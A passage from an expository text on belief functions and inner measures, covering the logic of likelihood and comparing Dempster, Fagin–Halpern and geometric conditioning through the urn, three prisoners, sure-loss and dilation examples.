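The set r(A) is the portion of probability committed to A, and the second equation requires that whatever is committed to both A and B is committed to their intersection. The theorem also follows from a construction by Revuz and Honeycutt, in which the points of X are the non-empty subsets of Ω and r(A) consists of those that lie inside A.

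The copying still works with that version. We make a copy of every non-empty subset of Ω, and μ distributes probability over the copies, though each single copy may have probability zero. The largest measurable collection of copies inside A* consists of the copies of subsets of A, so the inner measure of A* is μ(r(A)), which is Bel(A).

However, μ may not be countably additive. In the whole-number example, the copies of sets inside "greater than n" have total probability 1 for every n. If μ were countably additive, the intersection of these collections would also have probability 1, but no copy belongs to all of them. Choquet's version provides a countably additive μ, but r may then fail to preserve infinite intersections, and a point of X may no longer correspond to a set of outcomes.

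No other choice of copies avoids this. Under a countably additive probability on a σ-algebra, the inner measures of a shrinking sequence of events converge to the inner measure of their intersection. Shafer calls this property continuity. The whole-number example lacks it, since the beliefs stay at 1 while the intersection is empty. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) makes a related point about random sets, which are sets of outcomes chosen by chance. Random sets are equivalent to belief functions on finite spaces, but on infinite spaces they yield only a special class of belief functions.

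The theorem also has a version for structures other than algebras of events. In *Toward a Dempster-Shafer theory of concepts*, Frittella, Manoorkar and colleagues (2019) represent belief functions on formal concepts as inner measures of suitable probability functions. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with the features that those objects share.

### One logic for both

In 1990 Fagin, Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo published a formal logic for statements about likelihood. Its basic statements are linear inequalities such as

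l(rain) + 2·l(wind) ≥ 1,

where l(φ) is the likelihood of the formula φ. The words "and", "or" and "not" combine them into longer statements.

If l stands for probability, the axioms include the laws of propositional logic, the valid rules for linear inequalities and a few principles about l itself. Likelihoods are never negative, a tautology has likelihood 1, and equivalent formulas have equal likelihoods. The remaining principle is additivity:

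l(φ and ψ) + l(φ and not ψ) = l(φ).

The axioms for inner measures replace additivity with the inclusion–exclusion inequalities and the rule that a contradiction has likelihood 0. These axioms prove exactly the statements that hold for every inner measure. By Fagin and Halpern's theorem, a statement in this language holds for some inner measure exactly when it holds for some belief function, so the same axioms also work for belief functions. The language cannot express the difference that concerned Voorbraak, because it has no way to count the points at which a formula is true.

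A statement is satisfiable if some assignment of likelihoods of the relevant kind makes it true. Deciding satisfiability is NP-complete for probabilities, inner measures and belief functions, as it is in ordinary propositional logic. Roughly, this means a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

The problem is at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, because a propositional formula φ is satisfiable exactly when "l(φ) = 1" is. More surprisingly, it is no harder, even though n yes-or-no propositions give 2ⁿ outcomes and 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 possible focal sets. With five propositions, there are more than four billion possible focal sets.

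A short solution exists because a statement mentions only a limited number of formulas, say k. All that matters about a focal set is which of the k corresponding events contain it. We can therefore shrink the set by keeping, for each event that does not contain it, one outcome outside that event, and discarding the rest. (If every event contains the focal set, we keep any one outcome.) The smaller set has at most k outcomes and lies inside the same events. By a standard fact about linear equations, we can then rearrange the masses among these sets so that at most k + 1 of them are positive, without changing the k beliefs or the total. Copying turns the result into an inner measure on a space with at most k(k + 1) points. *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation* extends the NP-completeness result to statements about expected values and also uses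 mass functions to keep the solutions small.

### Lower bounds that are not belief functions

The agreement does not extend to sets of probabilities in general. Halpern gives two probability functions on four outcomes whose lower bounds violate the two-event inequality. They could describe a toss of two fair coins. In the first, the coins are independent and each of the four results has probability 1/4. In the second, a hidden mechanism makes the coins always land differently, so the two results with exactly one head have probability 1/2 each.

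| Event | Independent coins | Linked coins | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second coin heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both heads | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one head | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

For "at least one head", the inequality would require a lower bound of 1. The formula that recovers masses from beliefs gives this event a mass of −1/4. Adding every weighted average of the two probability functions to the set would not help, because all the lower bounds would stay the same.

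Refining the space by copying outcomes does not make these bounds the inner measure of any probability either. Unions and intersections in the original space become unions and intersections in the refined one, where every inner measure satisfies the inequality.

The failure also occurs without a contrived mechanism. Suppose we know that each coin is fair but know nothing about how the two are connected. They might always land the same way, so the lower bound for "at least one head" falls to 1/2, even further below the required 1. We know the exact probabilities of "first coin heads" and "second coin heads", but not of "both heads". The events with known probabilities therefore do not form an algebra, so the argument that inner measures are belief functions no longer applies.

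Sets of probabilities need a different axiom in the logic of likelihood. Halpern and Pucella (2002), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, show that several natural inequalities in the style of inclusion–exclusion are too weak to characterise upper bounds. One of their examples has four outcomes, a, b, c and d. The events {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} each have upper probability 1/2, and {a, b, c} has upper probability 3/4. Raising the 3/4 slightly violates none of those inequalities, but the result is no longer an upper probability. Each of a, b and c belongs to two of the three pairs, so under any probability function in the set, the probability of {a, b, c} is half the sum of the pairs' probabilities, which is at most 3/4.

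The axiom Halpern and Pucella use generalises this counting argument and comes from a 1985 theorem of Anger and Lembcke. If a list of events covers every outcome at least k times and every outcome in A at least n + k times, the events' upper probabilities must sum to at least k + n·Upper(A). With this axiom in place of additivity, they obtain a complete logic for upper probabilities, and satisfiability is again NP-complete. In the conclusion of *A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities*, they conjecture that a single underlying result explains why probabilities, inner measures, belief functions and upper probabilities behave so similarly.

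## Three ways to condition on an event without a probability

Inner measures and belief functions describe what someone knows at one moment. New information requires updating the bounds, and different update rules can produce very different results from the same initial bounds.

For measurable events, the standard method is the ratio formula. The probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that lies inside A:

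P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn with 30 red balls and 70 that are blue or yellow, looks at it, and truthfully tells us it is not blue. We want the new probability of red. "Red and not blue" is the same event as "red", so the numerator is 0.3. But "not blue" is the event "red or yellow", which is non-measurable, so we have no number for the denominator and the formula gives no answer.

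The bounds for "not blue" are 0.3 and 1, but we cannot just put bounds into the formula. "Yellow" has an upper bound of 0.7, and dividing that by the lower bound for "not blue" gives 0.7/0.3, which is more than 2. The calculation fails because the numerator is correct only if there are many yellow balls, while the denominator is correct only if there are none.

Suppes and Zanotti (1977), in *On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities*, observed that upper and lower probabilities have no single counterpart to conditional probability. The three candidates that have received the most attention differ in how they treat a focal set that straddles B, meaning one with members both inside and outside B. In the urn, {blue, yellow} straddles "not blue", while {red} lies inside it.

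### Dempster's conditioning

Dempster's rule works directly on the masses:

1. Cut each focal set down to its part in B and move its mass there.
2. Drop the focal sets that have no part in B.
3. Divide the remaining masses by their total, which is Pl(B).

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare this to using a cookie cutter in the shape of B. The part of a focal set that lies in B overlaps A exactly when the original set overlaps A ∩ B, so the new plausibility is

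Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B).

The new belief is 1 minus the new plausibility of not-A. In terms of the old beliefs, this is

Bel(A | B) = [Bel(A ∪ not-B) − Bel(not-B)] / [1 − Bel(not-B)].

When we learn "not blue", {red} keeps its mass of 0.3, and {blue, yellow} shrinks to {yellow} with mass 0.7. No focal set drops out, so we don't need to rescale the masses. Red now has probability exactly 0.3, and yellow, which previously had bounds of 0 and 0.7, now has probability exactly 0.7.

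Dempster obtained this procedure as a special case of his rule for combining two sources of evidence, in which all of the second source's mass is on B. Kerkvliet and Meester (2018), in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, reject the general rule but reach the same conditioning without it. They treat m(C) as the probability that our knowledge amounts to exactly C. This makes m an ordinary probability distribution over sets, which they condition on the set overlapping B. They then transfer each remaining set's mass to its intersection with B.

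Smets (1990), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, points out that the rule assumes that learning B does not change the probabilities of the points of X, apart from any rescaling. It only trims the sets that Dempster's mapping assigns to those points. For the urn, X has the points "one of the 30" and "one of the 70", with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 both before and after we learn B.

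The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that this needs a justification. If some of the 70 balls are blue, then hearing "not blue" is evidence that the ball is one of the 30. The news is irrelevant to which group the ball came from only if all 70 are yellow, so Dempster's answer of 0.3, as a statement about the contents of the urn, is correct only in that case.

### Fagin–Halpern conditioning

Fagin and Halpern instead condition each compatible probability on B by the ratio formula and report the lowest and highest results.

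A compatible probability for the urn gives blue some number a between 0 and 0.7, so "not blue" has probability 1 − a and

P(red | not blue) = 0.3 / (1 − a).

This is 0.3 if a = 0 and rises to 1 as a rises to 0.7. The new bounds are therefore 0.3 and 1 for red, and 0 and 0.7 for yellow. The rule requires no assumption about the mixture of blue and yellow balls. The bounds for red become wider because the news leaves the probability of red unchanged if all the unknown balls are yellow, but makes red certain if they are all blue.

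When Bel(B) is positive, every compatible probability gives B a positive value, and the bounds have a formula:

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not-A ∩ B)]

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / [Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(not-A ∩ B)].

P(B) is the sum of P(A ∩ B) and P(not-A ∩ B), so the ratio P(A ∩ B)/P(B) gets smaller as P(A ∩ B) falls or P(not-A ∩ B) rises. The ratio would be smallest if P(A ∩ B) took its lowest value, Bel(A ∩ B), and P(not-A ∩ B) took its highest, Pl(not-A ∩ B).

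A single compatible probability achieves both. We give each focal set's mass to a member in not-A ∩ B if the set has one, otherwise to a member outside B if it has one, and otherwise to any member. Only the focal sets inside A ∩ B then contribute to P(A ∩ B). Exchanging A and not-A gives the formula for the upper bound.

The same definition extends the ratio formula to non-measurable events in an ordinary probability space. Fagin and Halpern call the two bounds in this case the inner and outer conditional probabilities, and describe them as the best approximations to the true conditional probability given the available information.

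The formula was already in print before Fagin and Halpern derived it. It is equation 4.8 in Dempster's 1967 paper, where Fagin and Halpern remark that it is "lost in a welter of notation". They also found essentially the same expressions in an unpublished 1981 report by Peter Walley, a 1989 manuscript by Philippe Smets and Robert Kennes, and a paper by Luis de Campos, María Lamata and Serafín Moral that was about to appear in 1990. None of these works cites another as its source. Smets adds a 1989 article by B. Planchet to the list.

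### Geometric conditioning

Suppes and Zanotti proposed an alternative to Dempster's rule that also works on the masses but never cuts a focal set. It keeps the focal sets that lie wholly inside B, drops all the others, and divides the remaining masses by their total, which is Bel(B). Hence

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / Bel(B),

and the new plausibility of A is 1 minus the new belief in not-A. Caprio and Seidenfeld describe the rule as a natural dual of Dempster's, because it divides lower bounds where his divides upper bounds. Suppes and Zanotti chose the name "geometric" because the rule shares some properties with the classical concept of geometric probability.

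In the urn, only {red} lies inside "not blue", so only it keeps its mass. Rescaling raises that mass from 0.3 to 1, which makes red certain. That would be correct if all 70 unknown balls were blue.

| Rule | Red, after "not blue" | Yellow, after "not blue" | Contents of the urn that would justify the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70 yellow, no blue |
| Fagin–Halpern | 0.3 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 | any mixture |
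| Geometric | 1 | 0 | 70 blue, no yellow |

Suppes and Zanotti distinguished the two mass rules using the terms uncertainty and indeterminacy. Uncertainty falls when some of the possible sources of the answer are ruled out, and indeterminacy falls when a remaining source points to a smaller set than before. Geometric conditioning can reduce only uncertainty, but Dempster's rule can reduce both. They recommended neither rule for inference. They wrote that Dempster's theory did not seem to rest on intuitively appealing principles, but they had no alternative ready.

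The rules also differ in when they apply. Dempster's rule requires only Pl(B) > 0, so it fails only when B contradicts everything previously thought possible. The geometric rule requires Bel(B) > 0, so someone who starts with no evidence cannot use it to learn anything. Dubois and Prade (1990), in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, find that very counterintuitive. Fagin and Halpern impose the same condition on their own rule, but Gong and Meng relax it by applying the formula even when Bel(B) = 0, which amounts to ignoring the compatible probabilities that give B the value 0.

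### When the three rules agree

If no focal set straddles B, all three rules give the same bounds for every event A.

Dempster's conditioning and the geometric rule agree here because each focal set lies either entirely inside B, in which case both rules keep it whole, or entirely outside B, in which case both drop it. The remaining masses add up to Bel(B), which equals Pl(B) in this case, so both rules divide by the same number, p. After conditioning, the belief in A is the mass on focal sets inside A ∩ B divided by p, which is Bel(A ∩ B)/p. Its plausibility is the mass on focal sets that overlap A ∩ B divided by p, which is Pl(A ∩ B)/p.

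For Fagin–Halpern conditioning, every compatible probability P has P(B) = p, because P(B) lies between Bel(B) and Pl(B), which both equal p. The conditional probability of A is then P(A ∩ B)/p. Since P(A ∩ B) ranges from Bel(A ∩ B) to Pl(A ∩ B), the lowest and highest conditional probabilities are Bel(A ∩ B)/p and Pl(A ∩ B)/p, as before.

This covers every case in which B is measurable. If the belief function is the inner measure of a probability on a finite space, its focal sets are atoms, and a measurable event is a union of atoms, so no atom can straddle it. A need not be measurable. For example, if we learn that the ball is not red, all three rules leave {blue, yellow} as the only focal set, with mass 1, and give "blue" the bounds 0 and 1. When A is also measurable, the two bounds are equal and all three rules reduce to the ratio formula.

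Part of ordinary probability theory carries over under the same condition. Suppose that we divide the space into events B₁, …, Bₙ, each with positive belief, and that every focal set lies inside one of them. Kerkvliet and Meester note that a version of the law of total probability then holds:

Bel(A) = Bel(B₁) Bel(A | B₁) + … + Bel(Bₙ) Bel(A | Bₙ).

In the urn, dividing the outcomes into "red" and "not red" gives "red or yellow" a belief of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, which is correct.

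Any disagreement between the rules therefore comes from focal sets that overlap both B and its complement. The total mass on these sets is Pl(B) − Bel(B), and when it is small the rules differ little. If 60 of the 70 unknown balls turned out to be yellow, only 10 might be blue. Conditioning on "not blue" would then give red 0.3 under Dempster's rule, 1/3 under the geometric rule, and the interval from 0.3 to 1/3 under Fagin–Halpern conditioning.

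The three rules can agree even when a set straddles the event learnt. In the murder case with the short-sighted witness, the masses are 0.8 on {Peter, John} and 0.2 on {Peter, John, Mary}. If Mary proves to have an alibi, the larger set straddles the event learnt. Dempster's rule cuts that set down to {Peter, John}, while the geometric rule discards it. Both leave all the mass on {Peter, John}, so Peter and John each have bounds of 0 and 1. Fagin–Halpern conditioning gives the same bounds.

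### Choosing a member of B whenever possible

Fagin and Halpern describe a two-step process in which an agent picks a set with a known probability and then picks a member of it in some unknown way. They alter this process to explain the numbers that Dempster's rule gives. In the original process, if we learn that the result lies in B, the best bounds we can give for the probability of A are those of Fagin–Halpern conditioning, because the agent could pick members in any way.

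If the agent instead picks a member of B whenever the chosen set has one, the whole probability of a set that straddles B goes to its part in B. Nothing changes for sets wholly inside or outside B. Conditioning on B then removes the sets outside B and rescales the rest, which is exactly what Dempster's rule does to the masses.

For the urn, this means that whenever the ball is not red, it is yellow. "Not blue" is then certain, so learning it does not change the probability of red. The geometric rule fits the opposite change, in which the agent avoids B whenever possible. The ball is then blue whenever it is not red, so learning "not blue" leaves only red.

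Fagin and Halpern developed this explanation with the three prisoners problem in mind, where the event learnt is also non-measurable. They find the extra step somewhat unnatural, because merely learning that B happened gives no reason to think the process favoured it.

But Smets shows that the same numbers can arise without that step. In his example, an officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard a camp with three posts. Soldier 1 always goes to post 1 or 2, soldier 2 may go to any post, and soldier 3 always goes to post 1. An attacker knows these habits but not which soldier the officer picked. The masses are 1/3 on {post 1, post 2}, 1/3 on all three posts and 1/3 on {post 1}, so the belief that the guard is at post 1 is 1/3.

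Smets compares two ways the attacker might rule out post 2. In the first, post 2 is inaccessible and the soldiers know it, so they choose another post if they can. This is a literal case of choosing a member of B whenever possible. Soldier 1 would then certainly go to post 1, which raises the belief in post 1 to 2/3. In the second, the attacker sees that post 2 is empty. Smets again gets 2/3, because he leaves the probability of each soldier at 1/3, and the guard is at post 1 if the officer picked soldier 1 or soldier 3.

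Suppose the attacker also learns that soldier 2 had decided not to choose post 3 if soldier 1 chose post 1. The two cases then give different beliefs. If post 2 is inaccessible, soldier 1 must have chosen post 1, so soldier 2 did too, and the guard is certainly there. If the attacker has only seen that post 2 is empty, the belief that the guard is at post 1 stays at 2/3, because soldier 1 may have chosen post 2 and not been picked.

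When the attacker sees an empty post, Fagin–Halpern conditioning gives post 1 the bounds 1/2 and 1. The lower bound comes from the possibility that soldier 1 always chooses post 2 and soldier 2 always chooses post 3. An empty post 2 would then show that the officer had not picked soldier 1, leaving soldiers 2 and 3 equally likely. Smets replies to this kind of reasoning that the attacker has no probabilities for the soldiers' choices of post and should not assume that any exist. Someone who thinks each soldier has some unknown probability of choosing each post cannot give this reply, and must accept that the empty post could be evidence about who is on duty.

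### Why Dempster's interval lies inside the Fagin–Halpern interval

In the soldiers example, Dempster's interval for post 1 (2/3 to 1) lies inside the Fagin–Halpern interval (1/2 to 1). The same containment holds for every belief function and every pair of events for which both rules apply. Dempster knew this in 1967, and the altered process shows why it is true.

If we pick a member of B whenever possible, the mass of every straddling set goes to members inside B. The resulting probabilities are exactly the compatible probabilities that give B its highest value, Pl(B). Dempster's bounds are the lowest and highest conditional probabilities of A within this group, which is why the rule is also called maximum-likelihood updating. Fagin–Halpern conditioning takes the lowest and highest over a larger group that includes this one, so its interval contains Dempster's.

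The geometric interval also lies inside the Fagin–Halpern one, because it comes from the compatible probabilities that give B its lowest value, Bel(B). The intervals from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule need not overlap. For red, Dempster's rule gives 0.3 and the geometric rule gives 1.

Gong and Meng prove both results by comparing formulas. The argument for Dempster's upper bound starts with a compatible probability that gives A ∩ B its highest value, Pl(A ∩ B). This probability gives B at most Pl(B), so its conditional probability of A given B is at least Pl(A ∩ B)/Pl(B), which is Dempster's upper bound. The highest conditional probability therefore cannot be less than that bound.

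Dempster's lower bound for A exceeds the Fagin–Halpern one only if the part of some straddling set in B lies entirely inside A. In the soldiers example, {post 1, post 2} is such a set, because only post 1 remains once post 2 is ruled out. Dempster's upper bound is lower than the Fagin–Halpern one only if the part of some straddling set in B lies entirely outside A. In the urn example, where A is red, {blue, yellow} is such a set, because only yellow remains.

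Wider bounds are safer, but they can be too wide to support conclusions that seem warranted. Kerkvliet and Meester imagine a crime whose only suspects are a father, a mother and their son. The evidence puts mass 0.9 on {father, mother} and 0.1 on {son}, and we then learn that the culprit is a man. Dempster's rule gives the father's guilt a belief of 0.9, since the evidence against the parents now counts against him alone. Fagin–Halpern conditioning gives it bounds of 0 and 0.9, and Kerkvliet and Meester find 0.9 more appropriate than a lower bound of 0. The geometric rule makes the son's guilt certain, although only 0.1 of the original mass was on him.

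Apart from the numbers, this case has the same structure as the urn, with the son in place of red, the mother in place of blue and the father in place of yellow. Yet giving the father 0.9 seems reasonable, while giving yellow exactly 0.7 seems rash because the urn might contain no yellow balls. A rule that depends only on the masses must treat the two cases alike, so anyone who wants to treat them differently needs to consider where the masses came from.

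Dubois and Prade complain more generally that Fagin–Halpern conditioning can produce oblivion rather than learning. If no focal set lies inside A ∩ B or inside not-A ∩ B, and both events are possible, conditioning on B gives A the bounds 0 and 1. In the murder case, suppose that John, not Mary, has the alibi. Dempster's rule gives Peter the bounds 0.8 and 1, because a sober witness who saw a man must have seen Peter. The Fagin–Halpern formula gives Peter the bounds 0 and 1, even though Mary's plausibility was only 0.2 before the alibi. The lower bound is 0 because one compatible probability puts 0.8 on John and 0.2 on Mary, so conditioning on John's innocence leaves only Mary.

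### The result is again a belief function

Dempster's conditioning and the geometric rule produce new masses, so their results are belief functions. This is less obvious for Fagin–Halpern conditioning, since the lower bounds of a set of probabilities often do not form a belief function. De Campos, Lamata and Moral asked whether the result is always a belief function and left the question open. Fagin and Halpern proved that it is whenever Bel(B) is positive, and they regard this as their paper's main technical result.

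The proof constructs the new masses and uses a combinatorial argument to show that none is negative. On a finite space, we can get the same masses more quickly from a series of random draws. We first apply Dempster's rule, recording which sets are whole, because they were inside B from the start, and which are cut, because they came from a set that straddled B. We then draw sets independently, with their masses as probabilities, until we draw a whole one. The new mass of a set is the probability that it equals the union of all the sets drawn.

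This union is a random set, so the probabilities of its possible values form a mass function. We only need to check that the corresponding belief in A is the one that Fagin and Halpern's formula gives. The union lies inside A exactly when every set drawn does. If w is the total mass of the whole sets inside A and c is that of the cut sets inside A, this has probability

w + cw + c²w + … = w / (1 − c).

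Here w is Bel(A ∩ B)/Pl(B). The sets not inside A, whether whole or cut, overlap not-A, and their mass is Pl(not-A ∩ B)/Pl(B). Adding w to this mass gives 1 − c = [Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(not-A ∩ B)]/Pl(B), and dividing w by 1 − c gives the formula.

In the urn, {red} is whole with mass 0.3 and {yellow} is cut with mass 0.7. The first draw is {red} with probability 0.3, and then the union is {red}. Otherwise {yellow} is drawn at least once before {red}, and the union is {red, yellow}. The new masses are therefore 0.3 on {red} and 0.7 on {red, yellow}, so the bounds for red are still 0.3 and 1. The 0.7 originally on {blue, yellow} is now on a set that includes red.

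The new belief function gives the lowest and highest conditional probability of each event, but it can lose relations between events that held for every probability measure in the conditioned set. So someone who keeps only the belief function may get different bounds if they learn the same two facts in a different order.

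## The three prisoners problem and the cost of each rule

The three prisoners problem shows the drawbacks of both Dempster's rule and Fagin–Halpern conditioning. A governor has picked one of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, at random to receive a pardon, and the other two will be executed. The jailer knows who will be pardoned. Prisoner *a* asks him to name one of *b* and *c* who will die, arguing that at least one of them will die anyway, so the answer will tell *a* nothing about his own fate. The jailer truthfully says that *b* will die. Prisoner *a* now thinks his chance of living has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, because only he and *c* can still have the pardon.

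The statistician Persi Diaconis used the puzzle to criticize Dempster's rule in a 1978 review of Shafer's book, and returned to it with Sandy Zabell in the early 1980s. Fagin and Halpern took the story from Diaconis and their model of it from Diaconis and Zabell.

### Four outcomes and a missing probability

Each outcome is a pair (x, y), where x is the prisoner who lives and y is the prisoner the jailer says will die. The jailer never lies, and he never tells *a* that *a* will die. That leaves four outcomes: (a, b), (a, c), (b, c) and (c, b).

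The event "*a* lives" consists of (a, b) and (a, c) and has probability 1/3. The outcomes (b, c) and (c, b) each have probability 1/3 as well, because the jailer has no choice about what to say when *b* or *c* lives. These three events are the atoms of the algebra.

"The jailer says *b*" is the event {(a, b), (c, b)}. It is non-measurable because it contains only one of the two outcomes in the atom "*a* lives". Its lower bound is 1/3, since the jailer must say *b* if *c* lives, and its upper bound is 2/3, since he cannot say *b* if *b* lives.

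A Bayesian needs one more number, the chance x that the jailer names *b* when *a* lives. The outcome (a, b) then has probability x/3, and "the jailer says *b*" has probability x/3 + 1/3. The ratio formula gives

P(*a* lives | jailer says *b*) = (x/3) / (x/3 + 1/3) = x / (1 + x).

If the jailer tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, x is 1/2 and *a*'s chance of living stays at 1/3, as *a* promised when he asked. If the jailer names *b* only when he has to, x is 0 and hearing "*b*" means that *a* will die. If he names *b* whenever he can, x is 1 and *a*'s chance is 1/2. Gong and Meng point out that nothing in the story supports x = 1/2 over any other value, though many people find it the natural choice.

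### What each rule answers

The mass function puts 1/3 on each atom. Dempster's rule cuts {(a, b), (a, c)} down to {(a, b)}, drops {(b, c)} and keeps {(c, b)}. The two remaining sets have equal mass, so *a*'s chance is 1/2. Fagin–Halpern conditioning lets x range from 0 to 1, which gives *a* a chance between 0 and 1/2. Diaconis had suggested the same interval and asked whether the geometric rule might do better than Dempster's. The geometric rule discards {(a, b), (a, c)}, which gives *a* a chance of 0.

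| Rule | *a* lives, after "*b*" | *c* lives, after "*b*" | What the jailer does when *a* lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1/2 | 1/2 | always names *b* |
| Fagin–Halpern | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | unknown |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | never names *b* |

### Good news whatever the jailer says

If the jailer had named *c* instead, Dempster's rule would again raise *a*'s chance to 1/2, because *b* and *c* are in the same position in the story. Prisoner *a* can therefore work out before he asks that either answer will make him more confident of living.

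No single probability function behaves like this. Under any such function, *a*'s initial chance is a weighted average of his chances after the two answers:

P(*a* lives) = P(says *b*) P(*a* lives | says *b*) + P(says *c*) P(*a* lives | says *c*).

A prior probability is an average of its possible posteriors, so it must lie within their range. Here both posteriors are 1/2, but the prior is 1/3. The rule gives this result because its assumption about the jailer changes with his answer. After "*b*", the assumption is that he always names *b* when he can, and after "*c*", that he always names *c* when he can. Either could be true alone, but the two are incompatible.

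Fagin and Halpern describe the failure as a breach of L. J. Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would believe a claim to at least degree α on learning that q is true, and also on learning that q is false, should already believe it to at least degree α. Fagin–Halpern conditioning satisfies the principle. If both conditional beliefs are at least α, every compatible probability gives the claim at least α whether q is true or false, and so at least α overall. The belief in the claim is the lowest of these overall values, so it is also at least α.

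The breach can cost money. Suppose a cousin of *a* hears the whole conversation and bets at the prices that Dempster's rule supports. In the evening she gives *a* a 2/3 chance of dying, so she pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he dies. After the jailer has spoken, she values a ticket that pays a dollar if *a* lives at 50 cents, and buys one for 45. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so she has spent $1.05 to receive $1, and she would have done the same if the jailer had said *c*. Gong and Meng call this a sure loss. The geometric rule also produces a sure loss, with the tickets bought in the opposite order. The cousin pays 30 cents in the evening for the ticket on *a* living, then 90 cents for the ticket on his dying, and loses 20 cents.

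Fagin–Halpern conditioning cannot lead to a sure loss of this kind. If a compatible probability gives an event its lowest value, that value is an average of the event's conditional probabilities under the possible answers. At least one of these is no higher than the average, and the Fagin–Halpern lower bound after that answer is no higher either. So there is always an answer after which the bounds do not move above the old interval, and a similar argument shows that there is always one after which they do not move below it. Gong and Meng note that Walley and others regard this as the reason to accept only this rule.

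The argument from sure loss works only against someone who uses the bounds as prices. Someone who reads belief as the strength of the evidence and sets betting odds in some other way can reject its first step. The averaging argument is harder to answer, because *a* seems to make a mistake even if nobody offers him a bet.

Gong and Meng find the same fault in a much more ordinary setting, Simpson's paradox. Suppose a new drug cures 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, while the old drug cures 80% and 20%. If doctors give the new drug to 90 severe cases and 10 mild ones, it cures 36% overall. If they give the old drug to 10 severe cases and 90 mild ones, it cures 74%. Someone who bets by these rates will choose the old drug before learning how ill the patient is and the new one afterward, whether the case is mild or severe. The overall rates mix the two kinds of patient in different proportions,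 much as Dempster's rule uses one jailer for "*b*" and another for "*c*".

### Pearl's objections

The computer scientist Judea Pearl used the prisoners to make a different complaint in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, published in 1990. Before the jailer speaks, the belief function gives "the jailer says *b*" bounds of 1/3 and 2/3, so it is clear that a probability is missing. After the jailer makes one truthful remark, every interval shrinks to a point. The exact 1/2 looks as if it came from exact information, but nobody has learnt anything about how he chooses between names. Pearl calls this the mystery of the vanished interval. He also criticises the alternative, conditioning every compatible probability, because it usually gives bounds too broad to be informative, though he grants that they help to locate the gaps in what we know.

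Pearl also objects to how belief functions handle reasoning by cases. Suppose one rule says "if A then B" with certainty 0.9, and another says "if not A then B" with certainty 0.7. Whether or not A is true, we should believe B to at least degree 0.7. Builders of expert systems commonly turned the first rule into a mass of 0.9 on "not A, or B" and the second into a mass of 0.7 on "A or B", with the remaining mass on Ω in each case. Dempster's rule of combination intersects the focal sets and multiplies their masses. Only the intersection of "not A, or B" with "A or B" lies inside B, so the belief in B is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If we replace the second rule with four rules for subcases, with certainties 0.999, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the belief in B falls further, to about 0.06.

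The encoding causes much of this problem. A rule with certainty 0.9 is most naturally read as a conditional probability, but "not A, or B" is a different statement, true whenever A is false. Pearl argues that no better encoding is available in general, because when the probability of A is unknown, there may be no belief function with the bounds that the two conditional probabilities imply.

Shafer answered that Dempster's rule requires a certain kind of link between the evidence and the claims it bears on, and that the jailer's words in the three prisoners problem lack that link. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl asked him for a precise test that would forbid the rule in this puzzle and still allow its practical uses.

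### Less certain whatever the jailer says

Fagin–Halpern conditioning replaces an exact 1/3 with the interval from 0 to 1/2, whether the jailer says *b* or *c*. Bounds that widen whatever the answer are said to dilate. Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld sent an example to I. J. Good, who mentioned it in a 1974 article. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published a systematic study in 1993, using the other common name for Fagin–Halpern conditioning, the generalized Bayes rule.

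They prove that an event A can dilate on learning whether B is true only if some probability in the set makes A and B independent. When A dilates, its lower bound falls on learning B, so some probability in the set makes A less likely given B than it was before. Its upper bound also rises, so another probability makes A more likely given B. Weighted averages of these two probabilities are also in the set, and as the weight shifts from the first to the second, the correlation between A and B goes from negative to positive, so at some point it is zero. In the three prisoners problem, this happens at x = 1/2, when the jailer tosses a fair coin. Dilation therefore requires doubt about whether A and B are correlated, and in which direction.

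It also has a practical drawback. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, observe that it conflicts with a Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose someone offers *a*'s cousin a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if *a* lives. In the evening the ticket is worth 33 cents to her, so she would buy it. Once the jailer has named anybody, the ticket's lowest possible value is 0, so she refuses it if she buys only when the lower bound exceeds the price. She can foresee this, so she should be willing to pay a cent or two to avoid hearing the answer. A Bayesian never has that motive, because at worst the news leaves her choice unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an attempt by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele to save part of Good's result for sets of probabilities.

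Philosophers took more notice of dilation after Roger White published a version with a coin in 2010. Someone picks a proposition X that you know nothing about. They write whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. They paint over the markings so that only the writing shows, then toss the coin. It lands with X on top.

Before the toss, "heads" had probability 1/2. If X is true, the coin shows X exactly when it lands heads, and if X is false it shows X exactly when it lands tails. The coin is fair in either case, so "X on top" has probability 1/2. The conjunction "heads, and X on top" requires X to be true, so its probability is half that of X. Dividing gives

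P(heads | X on top) = P(X).

If the probability of X can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the new probability of heads. The same is true if not-X lands on top, since the probability of heads is then 1 − P(X).

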